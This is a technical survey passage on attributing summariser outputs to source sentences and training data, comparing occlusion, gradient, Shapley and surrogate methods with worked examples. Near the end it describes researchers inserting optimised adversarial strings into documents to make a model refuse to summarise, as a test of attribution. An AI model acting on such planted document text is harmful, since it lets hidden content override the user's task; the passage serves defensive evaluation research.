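To study words that do depend on the article, Xu and Durrett gave the summariser one source sentence at a time and recorded the highest probability it assigned to the word. One sentence was usually enough, with a median highest probability of 0.96 on XSum and close to 1 on CNN/Daily Mail. For words that did not reach 0.5 with any single sentence, they tried every pair of sentences. In 16.7% of cases on CNN/Daily Mail and 6.0% on XSum, some pair raised the probability by at least 0.5 over the best single sentence. These are presumably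 percentages of the words tested with pairs, not of all words, since three-quarters of the highest single-sentence probabilities on CNN/Daily Mail were 0.95 or above.

One such word is "UCI", part of the name of a mountain-bike competition, which BART generated although it does not appear in the article. No single sentence that Xu and Durrett list raises its probability above 0.16, but together a sentence about the rider's World Cup title and another about her last race raise it to 0.71. In a second example, BART combines a sentence about Charlotte Dujardin's Olympic dressage medals with one about her horse's retirement, and writes that Dujardin retired, not the horse. The pair test identifies the two sentences behind this error, which is the kind a developer would want to catch. However, most of the cases that Xu and Durrett examined occurred at the start of a summary, where the model was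 still selecting content, and were not really fusion.

### From a word to its source

Once ablation has shown that a word depends on the document, several methods can score the source tokens. Occlusion masks one token at a time and records how far the word's probability falls:

$$s_i = P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) - P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x_{\setminus i})$$

Here *x*∖*i* is the document with token *i* masked. This measure is comprehensiveness for a single token, and it is slow to compute because a 500-token article needs 500 extra runs of the model to explain one word. Xu and Durrett cut the running time by 97% by scoring whole sentences first and then occluding tokens only in the highest-scoring ones, but the shortcut doesn't suit words that depend on several sentences.

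Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs. The network represents each token as a vector *e*_i, and the gradient gives the effect on the model's output *q* for the chosen word of a tiny change to each number in that vector. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, write the input-gradient score as

$$s_i = \nabla_{e_i}\, q(x) \cdot e_i$$

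One backward pass gives the gradients for every token. The weakness of this method is saturation. When the model is almost certain of a word, small changes barely affect *q*, so the gradients can be near zero even for the tokens that made the model certain.

Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline *b* that contains no information, such as an input made up of mask tokens. It moves from the baseline to the real input in *m* equal steps and averages the gradients along the way:

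$$s_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_i}\, q\!\left(b + \frac{k}{m}(x - b)\right)$$

The earlier bridge document, in which sentences B and C both give the cost, shows the difference. As a toy model, let *q* = min(1, *B* + *C*), where each variable is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is absent. With both present, removing either one leaves *q* at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. The gradients are also 0, because *B* + *C* is past the point where *q* stops rising. Integrated gradients starts with both variables at 0 and raises them together to 1. Each variable's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, an average of 0.5. B and C therefore each score 0.5, and the scores add up to the whole change in *q*. However, the intermediate inputs are blends of vectors that correspond to no actual text, and a different baseline can give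 different scores.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It starts with the chosen word's score before the softmax and redistributes this amount, called relevance, through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the input. Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, give the relevance that unit *i* in one layer receives from unit *j* in the next as

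$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij} z_i + \dfrac{\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j) + b_j}{D}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\; R_j$$

In this formula *z*_i and *z*_j are the units' activations, *w*_ij is the weight between them, *b*_j is the bias of unit *j* (not the baseline above), *D* is the number of units in the lower layer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Apart from the effects of ε and the bias, each lower unit receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to unit *j*. For example, if unit *j* has a relevance of 8 and an activation of 4, with 3 coming from one lower unit and 1 from another, those units receive 6 and 2. A unit's total relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units above it. Negative relevance counts as evidence against the word.

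The formula doesn't cover steps where a network multiplies two vectors together. Tuckey and colleagues studied a summariser built on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time and often multiplies a vector of content by a "gate" of values between 0 and 1. Their rule passes all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. This is a convention, so the scores can't show whether what mattered was how much the gate let through.

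### Showing and hiding the highest-scored text

Xu and Durrett tested several of these methods on context-dependent words in XSum. They gave the summariser either only the highest-scored tokens or the full article with those tokens masked. They then repeated both tests with whole sentences, which they removed instead of masking. In all four tests they measured the loss, which is the negative log probability of the word that the full summariser had written. The loss was 4.61 with no document and 0.92 with the full document, equivalent to geometric mean probabilities of 0.01 and 0.40.

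| Ranking | Show 16 tokens (lower is better) | Mask 1 token (higher is better) | Mask 16 tokens (higher is better) | Show 1 sentence (lower is better) | Remove 4 sentences (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.52 | 1.06 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 1.49 |
| Occlusion | 2.23 | 1.30 | 2.98 | 1.97 | 2.44 |
| Input gradients | 2.19 | 1.47 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.08 | 1.56 | 3.46 | 1.68 | 2.60 |

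Integrated gradients had the best average in all four tests. Its lead over occlusion was clear for tokens but slight for sentences, and occlusion did better when Xu and Durrett removed just one sentence (1.86 against 1.74) or showed the model four (1.09 against 1.17). On tokens, attention weights from the last layer beat occlusion but not integrated gradients.

Occlusion became less effective as more tokens were masked, and with 16 masked it was hardly better than chance. This is surprising, because the test is itself a form of occlusion. A likely reason is that occlusion gives a low rank to tokens that duplicate each other, like B and C in the toy model. The results for random masking are also a reason to be cautious about the test, because they imply that masking 16 random tokens would have produced more than three-quarters of the rise in loss that integrated gradients achieved with 16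 masks.

Showing an individual word alone and masking it in the full article can give opposite impressions of its importance. Occlusion ranked "minister" highest for "Cameron". Showing only "minister" was nearly enough to produce the name, but masking it left the probability of "Cameron" at 0.99. For the first token of "Sadiq", the highest-ranked word was "Khan". Showing it alone had no effect, but masking it cut the probability from 0.97 to 0.38.

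Later evidence from a small LLM does not support the ranking of methods. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested attribution methods on classification tasks with Google's Gemma-2b. They masked the tokens each method scored highest and had a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text designed to change Gemma's answer. The better the method, the fewer tokens should need replacing. On film reviews, with a fine-tuned Gemma and one of three editing models, changing the answer required replacing an average of 35.5% of the tokens with occlusion, 45.7% with integrated gradients and 44.6% with random selection. Integrated gradients may have done worse because it was run with only five steps and a baseline of zeros. With the ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma, the gap between the methods and random selection narrowed, and on news articles no method consistently beat random selection.

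The purpose of the second language model was to avoid unnatural text. Under the instruction-tuned Gemma, over 90% of reviews containing mask tokens were less probable than 99% of the original reviews. Xu and Durrett had some reason to use masks because BART's pre-training included filling them in, but the same test on a current LLM could mostly measure the effect of unnatural text on the model.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also made every method contrastive, which suits generated text. They scored each input token's effect on the chosen output and on an alternative, and took the difference. For the Whitby summary, a contrastive score could help explain why the model wrote "drivers" rather than "cars". Sentence 4 might then score low despite making "drivers" more likely, because it made "cars" more likely too. *TokenShapley* (2025) applies word-level attribution to decoder-only models, including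 on summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. It attributes single tokens generated by Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B using Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over different combinations of the other parts.

### Fifty maps that barely differed

Tuckey and colleagues had already found that word-level attribution can fail badly. They trained an LSTM summariser with 21 million parameters on CNN/Daily Mail and used relevance propagation to make a saliency map, a set of scores over the source words, for each of the first 50 words of a summary. The 50 maps for an article were nearly identical. For an article about a plane crash in France, the maps for the summary's second word, "the", and its 25th, "investigation", were almost the same. Neither map highlighted "video" in the article, although the summary was largely about a video.

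Either the method had failed or the model used the article in much the same way at every step. The second possibility is plausible because the summaries were very poor. They conveyed the general subject but garbled the facts and soon became repetitive. The phrase "the video was found by a source close to the investigation" appears at least twice in the summary about the plane crash. Tuckey and colleagues suspected that most of the information passed from the encoder to the decoder at the start, and that attention made little difference at each step. When they discarded the relevance that flowed through attention, the maps hardly changed.

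To check whether the maps were right, they averaged the absolute scores across all 50 and deleted the highest-ranked words from the article. As a control, they deleted the lowest-ranked words instead. For the plane crash article, deleting the highest-ranked words reduced the summary to a string of placeholders for unknown words, while deleting the lowest-ranked 7% left it roughly as good as before. For another article, the two deletions did similar damage.

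They did not report how often each outcome occurred, and they chose absolute scores because these seemed to give the best results. Because they averaged the maps, the test could not show whether any one map explained its own word. Even so, the map that passed the test looked no more sensible than the one that failed, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against judging faithfulness by eye.

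### Tracing unsupported words to training examples

Some generated words have no basis in the document, so it makes more sense to look for their source in the training data. Xu and Durrett's fine-tuning region can suggest that a phrase came from that data, but it does not identify the examples responsible. Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) try to find those examples in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*.

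Earlier influence methods estimate how the probability of an output would change if a given training example had more weight. Ladhak and colleagues object that making a wrong summary less likely does not make the right one more likely, because the model could write countless other things. So they pair each erroneous summary *ŷ* with a minimally corrected version *y*. Starting from the trained summariser, they take a few training steps towards the corrected summaries and, separately, a few towards the erroneous ones. Each training example, with document *x*′ and reference summary *y*′, then gets the score

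$$S(x', y') = \ell(x', y'; \theta^{y}) - \ell(x', y'; \theta^{\hat{y}})$$

where ℓ is the loss, and θ^y and θ^ŷ are the model's weights after training on the corrections and on the errors. A high score means that the example fits the erroneous model better than the corrected one, which suggests that it taught the error. As a last step, they train a classifier to separate the 500 highest-scored examples from the 500 lowest, and use it to rank the training data.

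To test the method, the researchers planted errors in XSum. In one swap, they changed "England" to "China" in 2,383 reference summaries but left the articles unchanged. One altered summary had China reaching the quarter-finals with a goal by England's Lucy Bronze. They then trained BART on the altered data and used five summaries in which it had made the same mistake to search for the planted examples. Across four such swaps, the method's mean average precision was 93.15 out of 100, compared with 12.91 for BM25, a standard keyword search, and 3.21 for TracIn, an influence method that uses gradients. Most of the advantage came from the contrast, without which the score for one swap fell from 96.40 to 17.72.

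They also tested their method on errors they had not planted. They corrected 20 summaries of *New York Times* articles in which BART had named people who did not appear in the article, removed the 50,000 training examples that their method ranked as most suspect, and retrained. The rate of such invented names fell from 18.05% to 5.24%, while ROUGE dropped by about two points. When they used TracIn to choose the 50,000 examples, the rate was still 17.86%.

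Retraining the model without the suspected examples gives unusually good evidence because it directly tests whether they cause the errors. But it tests the effect of thousands of examples together on a type of error, so it does not establish which example led BART to write a particular name. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes the training data contain errors, so it may be less useful when the data are clean. It also requires access to the training data and the means to retrain the model, which users of proprietary LLMs do not have.

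### Document or memory in a large language model

One could repeat Xu and Durrett's ablation on an open LLM by leaving the article out of the prompt and using the base model, before instruction tuning, as the language model. Nobody seems to have redrawn their map this way, although some recent work uses parts of this approach. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) compares an LLM's output distributions with and without a key sentence of the context. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded, like the L1 distance, but it studies question answering, not summarisation.

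*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing the document on whole summaries. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 25 classic books, once from the full text and once from only the title and author, and both models then judged which summaries were more complete. On average, the summaries from the full text were rated more complete for every combination of summarising model and judge. For some books the summaries from memory did better, including *Ulysses* in most cases and *The Count of Monte Cristo* in some. This was partly because the models sometimes handled the full text poorly. For example, some of Gemini's full-text summaries of the *Divine Comedy* were incomplete. *Attention Flows* (2026) makes the same comparison on a larger scale, with 5,400 summaries of 150 novels by nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1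 Pro.

These comparisons show what a model can produce from memory, but not how much it relies on memory when it has the book. Fu and colleagues told the models to use only the text, but could not check whether they did.

In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) try to divide a single output between the two sources. They split it into minimal statements and count a statement as contextual if the document entails it and as parametric if not. By this measure, the English answers of most of the models they tested were 70 to 75% contextual when the models had enough context, while those of OpenAI's o3 and Qwen 3 235B, which reason before answering, were only about 55% contextual. Llama 3.2 90B's meeting summaries were 83% contextual, and a prompt designed to make the model use the document more raised this to 91%. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories describe the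 text and not its origin. Their measure is close to source consistency, so a remembered "North Yorkshire" would count as contextual, and "town" might count as parametric even if the model had inferred it from the article.

The sources are easier to tell apart when they disagree. If someone edits the Whitby item to put the town in Kent and the summary still says North Yorkshire, the county must have come from the weights. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) cites studies in which models often ignored context that conflicted with what they had learned in training. Yet when Tao and colleagues swapped the names of people and places in their documents, the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers drawn from the context fell only from 76% to 65%, so the model still mostly followed the false version. Neither finding shows what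 a model does when the document agrees with what it learned in training, as will often happen in summaries of well-known events.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) address that case in *The Attribution Blind Spot* by examining the model's internal vectors. They ran nine open models with and without a short Wikipedia passage and measured how these vectors shifted. From the shifts, a simple classifier could distinguish passages presumed to be in the training data from those presumed to be new. Its area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance, while methods that used only the probability of the passage itself reached at most 0.60. Most of the tests involved continuing a text. In a small trial with summaries, the result held up for a Qwen model but weakened for a Mistral one.

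Yu and colleagues stress that having seen a document only makes recall possible, and that their method does not establish which source a model used for any particular output. Their labels are also questionable. They treat passages from before March 2017 as seen and those from after February 2018 as unseen, but the models are recent enough that their training data very probably included Wikipedia pages from well after 2018. The classifier may therefore be detecting a passage's age, or how widely it has spread on the web, rather than whether the model has seen it.

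## Explaining a whole summary by perturbing the document

Scoring a document's influence on a whole summary is hard for two reasons. First, an attribution method requires a number that changes when the document changes, but a summariser returns text. Second, sentences can matter jointly, as B and C do in the bridge document, but a document has too many combinations of sentences to test them all. An article of 20 sentences has 2²⁰, or about a million, and testing each one requires a run of the model.

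Scalarizers deal with the first obstacle. Monteiro Paes and colleagues developed them for MExGen, a framework that deals with the second obstacle by testing only some of the combinations and splitting only the most important sentences into smaller parts.

### How MExGen scores a document

MExGen first divides the document into sentences, and later divides a few of these into phrases. To find the phrases, a parser arranges the words of a sentence in a tree, attaching each word to the one it depends on. The program works down from the root, treats any branch of at most ten words as a phrase, and splits longer branches again. A second pass rejoins fragments, such as the pieces of a noun phrase. Sentence 4 of the Whitby item might become "The council voted", "to close the bridge to cars from 1 March" and "but pedestrians may still use it".

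The next step is to choose a scalarizer. This is either the average log probability of the original summary or, for a model that returns only text, the similarity between the original summary and a new one generated from the perturbed document. One similarity measure is BARTScore, the average log probability that a second model assigns to the original summary when given the new one as input. Text-only scalarizers are slower because the model has to generate a summary for each perturbed document instead of scoring an existing one.

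MExGen then needs an attribution algorithm, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried three. The simplest is leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to larger units. If *x* is the document and *S* the scalarizer, sentence *s* gets the score

$$\xi_s = S(x) - S(x \setminus \{s\})$$

The second algorithm approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The Shapley value of a sentence is the average effect of removing it, taken over different sets *A* of sentences that are already missing. For a document *D* of *d* sentences,

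$$\phi_s = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{1}{\binom{d-1}{k}}\sum_{\substack{A \subseteq D \setminus \{s\} \\ |A| = k}}\left[S(x \setminus A) - S(x \setminus (A \cup \{s\}))\right]$$

The inner sum and its fraction average the effect over all sets of the same size, and the outer sum averages over the sizes. The sentences' scores add up to *S* for the full document minus *S* for an empty one.

Since this formula requires every combination, MExGen uses local Shapley values, or L-SHAP. To score a sentence, L-SHAP considers only the two sentences on each side of it and removes at most two of these four at a time. The formula printed by Monteiro Paes and colleagues sums the averages for the different set sizes without dividing by the number of sizes. With their settings, this makes every score three times what it would be with the division but doesn't change the ranking.

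The third algorithm, C-LIME, is a constrained version of LIME, the surrogate method that did well in the ERASER experiments. It removes random sets of sentences, records *S* each time, and fits a linear surrogate model to the results:

$$\xi = \arg\min_{w}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(z^{(i)})\left(w^{T}z^{(i)} - S(x^{(i)})\right)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

Here *x*^(i) is the *i*-th perturbed document, and *z*^(i) is a list of ones and zeros showing which sentences it keeps. The function π weights the samples, and *R* is an optional penalty on large or numerous weights, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues left out so that every sentence would get a score. The fitted weights *w* are the attribution scores. LIME typically uses thousands of samples, whatever the length of the text, and may remove any number of parts at once. C-LIME uses ten samples per sentence and removes at most three sentences at a time, which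 keeps the perturbed documents close to the original.

The table shows what these settings imply for a 20-sentence article. The L-SHAP count applies if the method reuses results where neighbourhoods overlap.

| Algorithm | What it removes | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Each sentence alone | 21 |
| L-SHAP | Up to three sentences that are close together | 159 |
| C-LIME | Up to three sentences from anywhere, chosen at random | 200 |
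| Exact Shapley values | Every combination | 1,048,576 |

Finally, MExGen refines the result by splitting up to three sentences whose scores exceed a threshold into phrases, then running the algorithm again on the phrases and the unsplit sentences. If two of the 20 sentences become four phrases each, the second round has 26 units and C-LIME needs another 260 calls. The two rounds take 460 calls in total, whereas splitting all 20 sentences into four phrases each from the start would take 800.

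In an XSum example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the explanation highlights "M54" in an article whose summary says "motorway", a link that a text search would have missed. However, the scores apply to the whole summary, so the reader has to work out which phrase in the document goes with which word in the summary.

### Two answers for the bridge document

In the bridge document, sentence B gives the cost and sentence C repeats it. The average log probability of the summary was −0.3 with the full document, −0.4 without B, −0.4 without C, and −2.1 without either. Leave-one-out therefore gives B and C a score of 0.1 each.

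To calculate Shapley values for the pair, keep A and D in place throughout. Removing B costs 0.1 if C is still there and 1.7 if C has already gone:

$$\phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(-0.3 - (-0.4)) + (-0.4 - (-2.1))\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 1.7) = 0.9$$

By symmetry C also gets 0.9, and together the two scores account for the whole drop of 1.8.

Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The leave-one-out score is the effect of deleting one sentence from this document, which is useful to an editor who wants to know whether a cut would change the summary. The Shapley value is a sentence's share of the credit for what the two sentences do together, which is useful to a reader who wants to know where the cost could have come from. Adding the leave-one-out scores predicts a drop of 0.2 from removing both sentences, but the actual drop is 1.8. Reading the Shapley value as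 the effect of a single deletion predicts a drop of 0.9, but the actual drop is 0.1. Neither number shows which sentence the model used when it had both.

A linear surrogate fitted to the same four values by ordinary least squares also gives B and C weights of 0.9. But it predicts an average log probability of 0.1 for the full document, which is impossible because log probabilities can't exceed 0. This happens because a linear surrogate adds the effects of B and C, which aren't additive here.

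L-SHAP can detect this redundancy because B and C are adjacent. If C came ten sentences later, as can easily happen when a news article returns to its opening facts, L-SHAP would never remove C while scoring B, and both scores would fall back to about 0.1. C-LIME can remove distant sentences together, but it samples only 200 combinations, and a 20-sentence article has 1,350 ways to remove up to three sentences.

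### How much the extra calls gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the algorithms on the first 100 test articles of XSum and of CNN/Daily Mail, using two summarisers, a DistilBART with 306 million parameters and Flan-UL2 with 20 billion. They also tested PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in the SHAP software library, which groups tokens into clusters by its own rule and gives every token in a cluster the same score. They let PartitionSHAP make as many model calls as C-LIME or L-SHAP, whichever made more. The table gives the area under the perturbation curve (AUPC) up to 20% of tokens, where higher is better.

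| Dataset and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBART | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |

The advantage over PartitionSHAP is large for DistilBART, at 14.7 against 10.7 on XSum, but small for Flan-UL2, at 31.7 against 30.7 on CNN/Daily Mail. With only 100 articles and no error estimates for the areas, the smaller gap is weak evidence. The paper's claim that C-LIME consistently outperforms the other methods is too strong, because L-SHAP ties with it in one row and beats it in another.

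On DistilBART, C-LIME makes many more model calls than leave-one-out but raises the area by only 0.6 and 0.3 points on the two datasets. On Flan-UL2, the gain is about 3 points on both datasets, and leave-one-out scores lower than PartitionSHAP. This difference between the models could be due to their sizes or to their different scalarizers.

Part of the advantage over PartitionSHAP may come from using sentences and phrases as units instead of clusters of tokens. To control for this, Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran the Captum library's implementation of LIME on the same units. In the one case they could test, DistilBART on XSum, MExGen's ranking still produced a larger drop in log probability than LIME's. This suggests C-LIME's restrictions on sampling help, though the result covers only one small model.

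### Deleting half the article at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, also fit a linear surrogate, but they sample very differently. Each sentence has an even chance of being left out, so a typical sample lacks about half the article. Let *v* be a list of ones and zeros that records which sentences remain, and *f*(*v*) the probability that the model gives the original statement when it reads only those. The surrogate predicts the logit of this probability,

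$$g(v) = \log\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

which can take any value, whereas a probability must lie between 0 and 1. For a summary sentence of ordinary length, *f*(*v*) is usually tiny and the logit is almost the same as the log probability.

ContextCite fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty for the total size of the weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_{s=1}^{d}|w_s|$$

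The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so if only a few sentences matter, they can be found with fewer samples than there are sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 samples were enough to find the two sentences, out of 98 in the context, that accounted for most of the response.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that summaries are sparse in this way. They removed each sentence of CNN/Daily Mail articles in turn and called it relevant to a summary sentence if the removal changed that summary sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. Few sentences qualified, but this leave-one-out test misses redundant sentences. If the bridge summary has five tokens, removing B lowers its total log probability by 0.5, so its probability falls by a factor of only about 1.6, and neither B nor C would count as relevant.

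ContextCite's own samples are much better at exposing such pairs. Both B and C are missing from about a quarter of them, however far apart they are. When C-LIME removes sentences from a 20-sentence article, only one of the 190 possible pairs and 18 of the 1,140 possible triples include both. The drawback is that ContextCite's samples leave out about half the article, so its weights describe a sentence's average effect across many badly damaged articles, which may differ from its effect in the complete one.

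The summarisation experiment used up to 1,000 validation articles from CNN/Daily Mail, with an average of 32.4 sentences. Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini summarised each article in up to three sentences, and the researchers explained each summary sentence separately. They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and the similarity between source and summary sentences. One measure was the drop in log probability after removing the one, three or five highest-scored sentences. The other was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether the scores predict the effects of random deletions:

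$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\{f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m)\},\ \{w \cdot v_1, \dots, w \cdot v_m\}\right)$$

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation and *w* now stands for the scores of whichever method is being tested.

Even with 32 samples, ContextCite matched or outperformed the other methods, and more samples could improve it. Attention weights performed almost as well as ContextCite with Llama but did poorly with Phi. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the values in its text.

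Both measures need careful interpretation. When only one sentence is removed, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it picks the sentence with the largest individual effect by definition. LDS compares only the order of the predictions, not their size. On the four versions of the bridge document, scores of 0.1 each and scores of 0.9 each both rank the full document first, the two single deletions equal, and the double deletion last. Both would therefore get a perfect LDS, although they imply very different effects. ContextCite also saves fewer calls on news than the Antarctica example suggests, since leave-one-out needs about 33 calls for an average CNN/Daily Mail article. For roughly the same number of calls, ContextCite adds information about joint deletions.

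A stricter test uses cases where the cause is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted short adversarial strings into Wikipedia articles, optimising the strings to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise the articles. The attack worked on only about 2% of articles, leaving 22 examples, and ContextCite ranked the sentence with the inserted string first in 85% of them. In one apparent failure, the top-ranked sentence was instead about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused when the researchers removed the string, so ContextCite's ranking may well have been right. Refusals are unusually easy to explain, though, because a single passage can trigger them, whereas an ordinary summary rarely depends so heavily on one sentence.

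### A surrogate trained in advance

MExGen and ContextCite start from scratch for each document. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* proposes to do most of the computation once, in advance. Its method, ESCI, needs only the text that the LLM returns.

ESCI first trains an energy model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number *E* that should be low when the two belong together. Training contrasts each real pair (*x*, *y*) with a set *N* of false ones:

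$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{-E(x,\,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,\,y)/\tau} + \sum_{(x',\,y') \in N} e^{-E(x',\,y')/\tau}}$$

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates the pairs. Some false pairs contain a response by a person or another LLM, which teaches the network to recognise the target model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, which teaches it to recognise related content.

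A second network then learns to select prompt sentences for a chosen part of the response, *y*_T. Its output is a mask *m* with a value between 0 and 1 for each prompt sentence, and it minimises

$$E(x_m,\, y_T) - E(x - x_m,\, y_T) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here *x*_m is the prompt weighted by the mask, *x* − *x*_m is the remainder, and the last term favours short selections. The first two terms resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness, since the selected sentences should fit the output well and the remaining ones badly. But the energy model, not the LLM, measures this fit. Without an optional extra stage of training, ESCI doesn't use the LLM's responses to prompts with parts missing. It can therefore learn which sentences usually go with an output without learning which ones influenced it, and the paper describes the method as observational, not causal.

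One of its tests gave the energy model an output sentence, a true source and a distractor on the same topic. The model ranked the true source higher in 95.4% of 500 cases, compared with 57.2% when it had learned only the LLM's style. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote these cases, and a source counted as "true" if it logically supported the output. The test is therefore a good measure of whether the network can recognise support, but not of whether it can recognise influence.

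Neither of the paper's two tasks is document summarisation. In HC3, LLMs freely answer questions from Reddit and from fields such as medicine and law. For WikiBio, the researchers turned tables of facts about people into lists of single-fact sentences and had an LLM write a biography from them. WikiBio is closer to summarisation because the facts come from the prompt and the wording from the model, but the model doesn't have to pick out what matters in a long text.

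On WikiBio, the paper compares ESCI with self-explanations, where the LLM itself scores the importance of each prompt sentence. The table shows the paper's faithfulness gap, introduced earlier (higher is better).

| Method | Entailment, Llama | Entailment, Gemma | Cosine, Llama | Cosine, Gemma | Log probability, Llama | Log probability, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
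| Self-explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.147 | 0.014 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

ESCI beats self-explanation in five of the six columns. The exception is Gemma-2-9B under entailment, which the paper treats as its main measure, so the evidence against self-explanation is mixed on that measure. LIME beats ESCI in every column. Simple string matching between the facts and the output also beats ESCI by a wide margin on the cosine and log probability measures, partly because biographies written from lists of facts tend to reuse the facts' wording. String matching would find fewer matches in an abstractive summary.

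The case for ESCI therefore depends on it needing fewer queries. The researchers used 20,000 queries to train it and none afterwards, while their version of LIME used 1,000 queries for each prompt, so ESCI uses fewer in total after 20 prompts. C-LIME would need only about 150 queries for a prompt of the same average length, 15 sentences, so ESCI would use fewer than C-LIME only after about 133 prompts. The trained networks are also specific to a task, so a summarisation service would first need new training data.

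### Longer documents and collections

For long reports, even one call per sentence takes a lot of compute, and recent work tries to avoid it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) analyses how many calls it takes to approximate all leave-one-out values at once, provided that the model's responses are stable enough. The paper also lists three shortcuts from earlier work: storing intermediate computations for reuse, scoring large blocks before small ones, and replacing the model with one that needs less compute. All of these make leave-one-out faster without changing what it measures, so even a perfect approximation would still give B and C 0.1 each.

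Shapley values account for redundancy but require more computation. *TracLLM* (2025), which proposes a framework for tracing an LLM's output to passages in a long context, describes the usual way to estimate them: adding the passages one at a time in random order, crediting each with the change it makes, and averaging over many orders. With 200 passages, even a small sample of ten orders takes about 2,000 calls.

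For collections of documents, *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) introduces Cluster Shapley, which uses similarity between documents to approximate their Shapley values with less computation, and applies it to LLM summaries of Amazon product reviews. The approach seems well suited to redundant documents, since these are likely to be similar. In the bridge example, treating B and C as one unit would reveal their joint effect of 1.8 with a single deletion.

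The same paper shows that simple rules approximate Shapley values poorly. Giving every review equal credit produced an average error of more than 150%, and dividing credit by relevance produced one of more than 30%. These errors are measured against the Shapley values themselves, so they don't show that Shapley values describe how the model used the reviews.

Researchers have also begun to use the scores to improve summaries. *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025) uses ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced a model's output, then uses these sentences to guide a new summary by the same type of model. If the new summary is better, the selected sentences were useful, but this doesn't prove that they shaped the first summary. A good extractive summariser might have chosen equally helpful sentences without access to the model.

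### Why a low score does not explain an omission

The Whitby summary leaves out the £2.4 million repair cost, which appears only in sentence 3. Deleting that sentence would probably have little effect on the summary's probability, so sentence 3 would score close to zero. But this score mostly restates the omission. Every score in this section so far measures support for the words the model wrote, so none of them explains why the model left out the cost.

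A low score doesn't reliably show that content is missing from the summary. B and C each score only 0.1 under leave-one-out, although the summary includes the cost they report.

Panawenna (2025), in *Enhancing the Explainability of Transformer-Based Abstractive Summarization Models*, uses low attribution scores to explain what a summary omits. The system computes the scores from gradients or attention weights, then selects sentences that score below the document's average and contain one of its key phrases. It then gives the document, the summary and these sentences to a separate LLM, which explains what the summariser left out and why.

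The first two steps find content that may be important and seems to have had little influence, which is useful in itself. But the second LLM's only information about the summariser's computation is a list of low-scoring sentences, so any reason it gives for an omission, such as that a detail was too technical, is a guess. Panawenna's automatic evaluation doesn't test these reasons. It compares the explanations with source sentences whose key phrases are missing from the summary, so an explanation can score well by mentioning omitted content even if its stated reason is wrong.

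The comparison with a baseline is also discouraging, because the attribution scores apparently made almost no difference to the quality of the explanations. For the baseline, Panawenna had the same LLM explain the omissions using only the document and summary. On 50 medical articles summarised by a version of PEGASUS, adding attention-based scores raised the explanations' BERTScore from 0.800 to 0.804. Medical professionals who rated explanations for five articles gave the two versions average scores of 3.17 and 3.16 out of 5.

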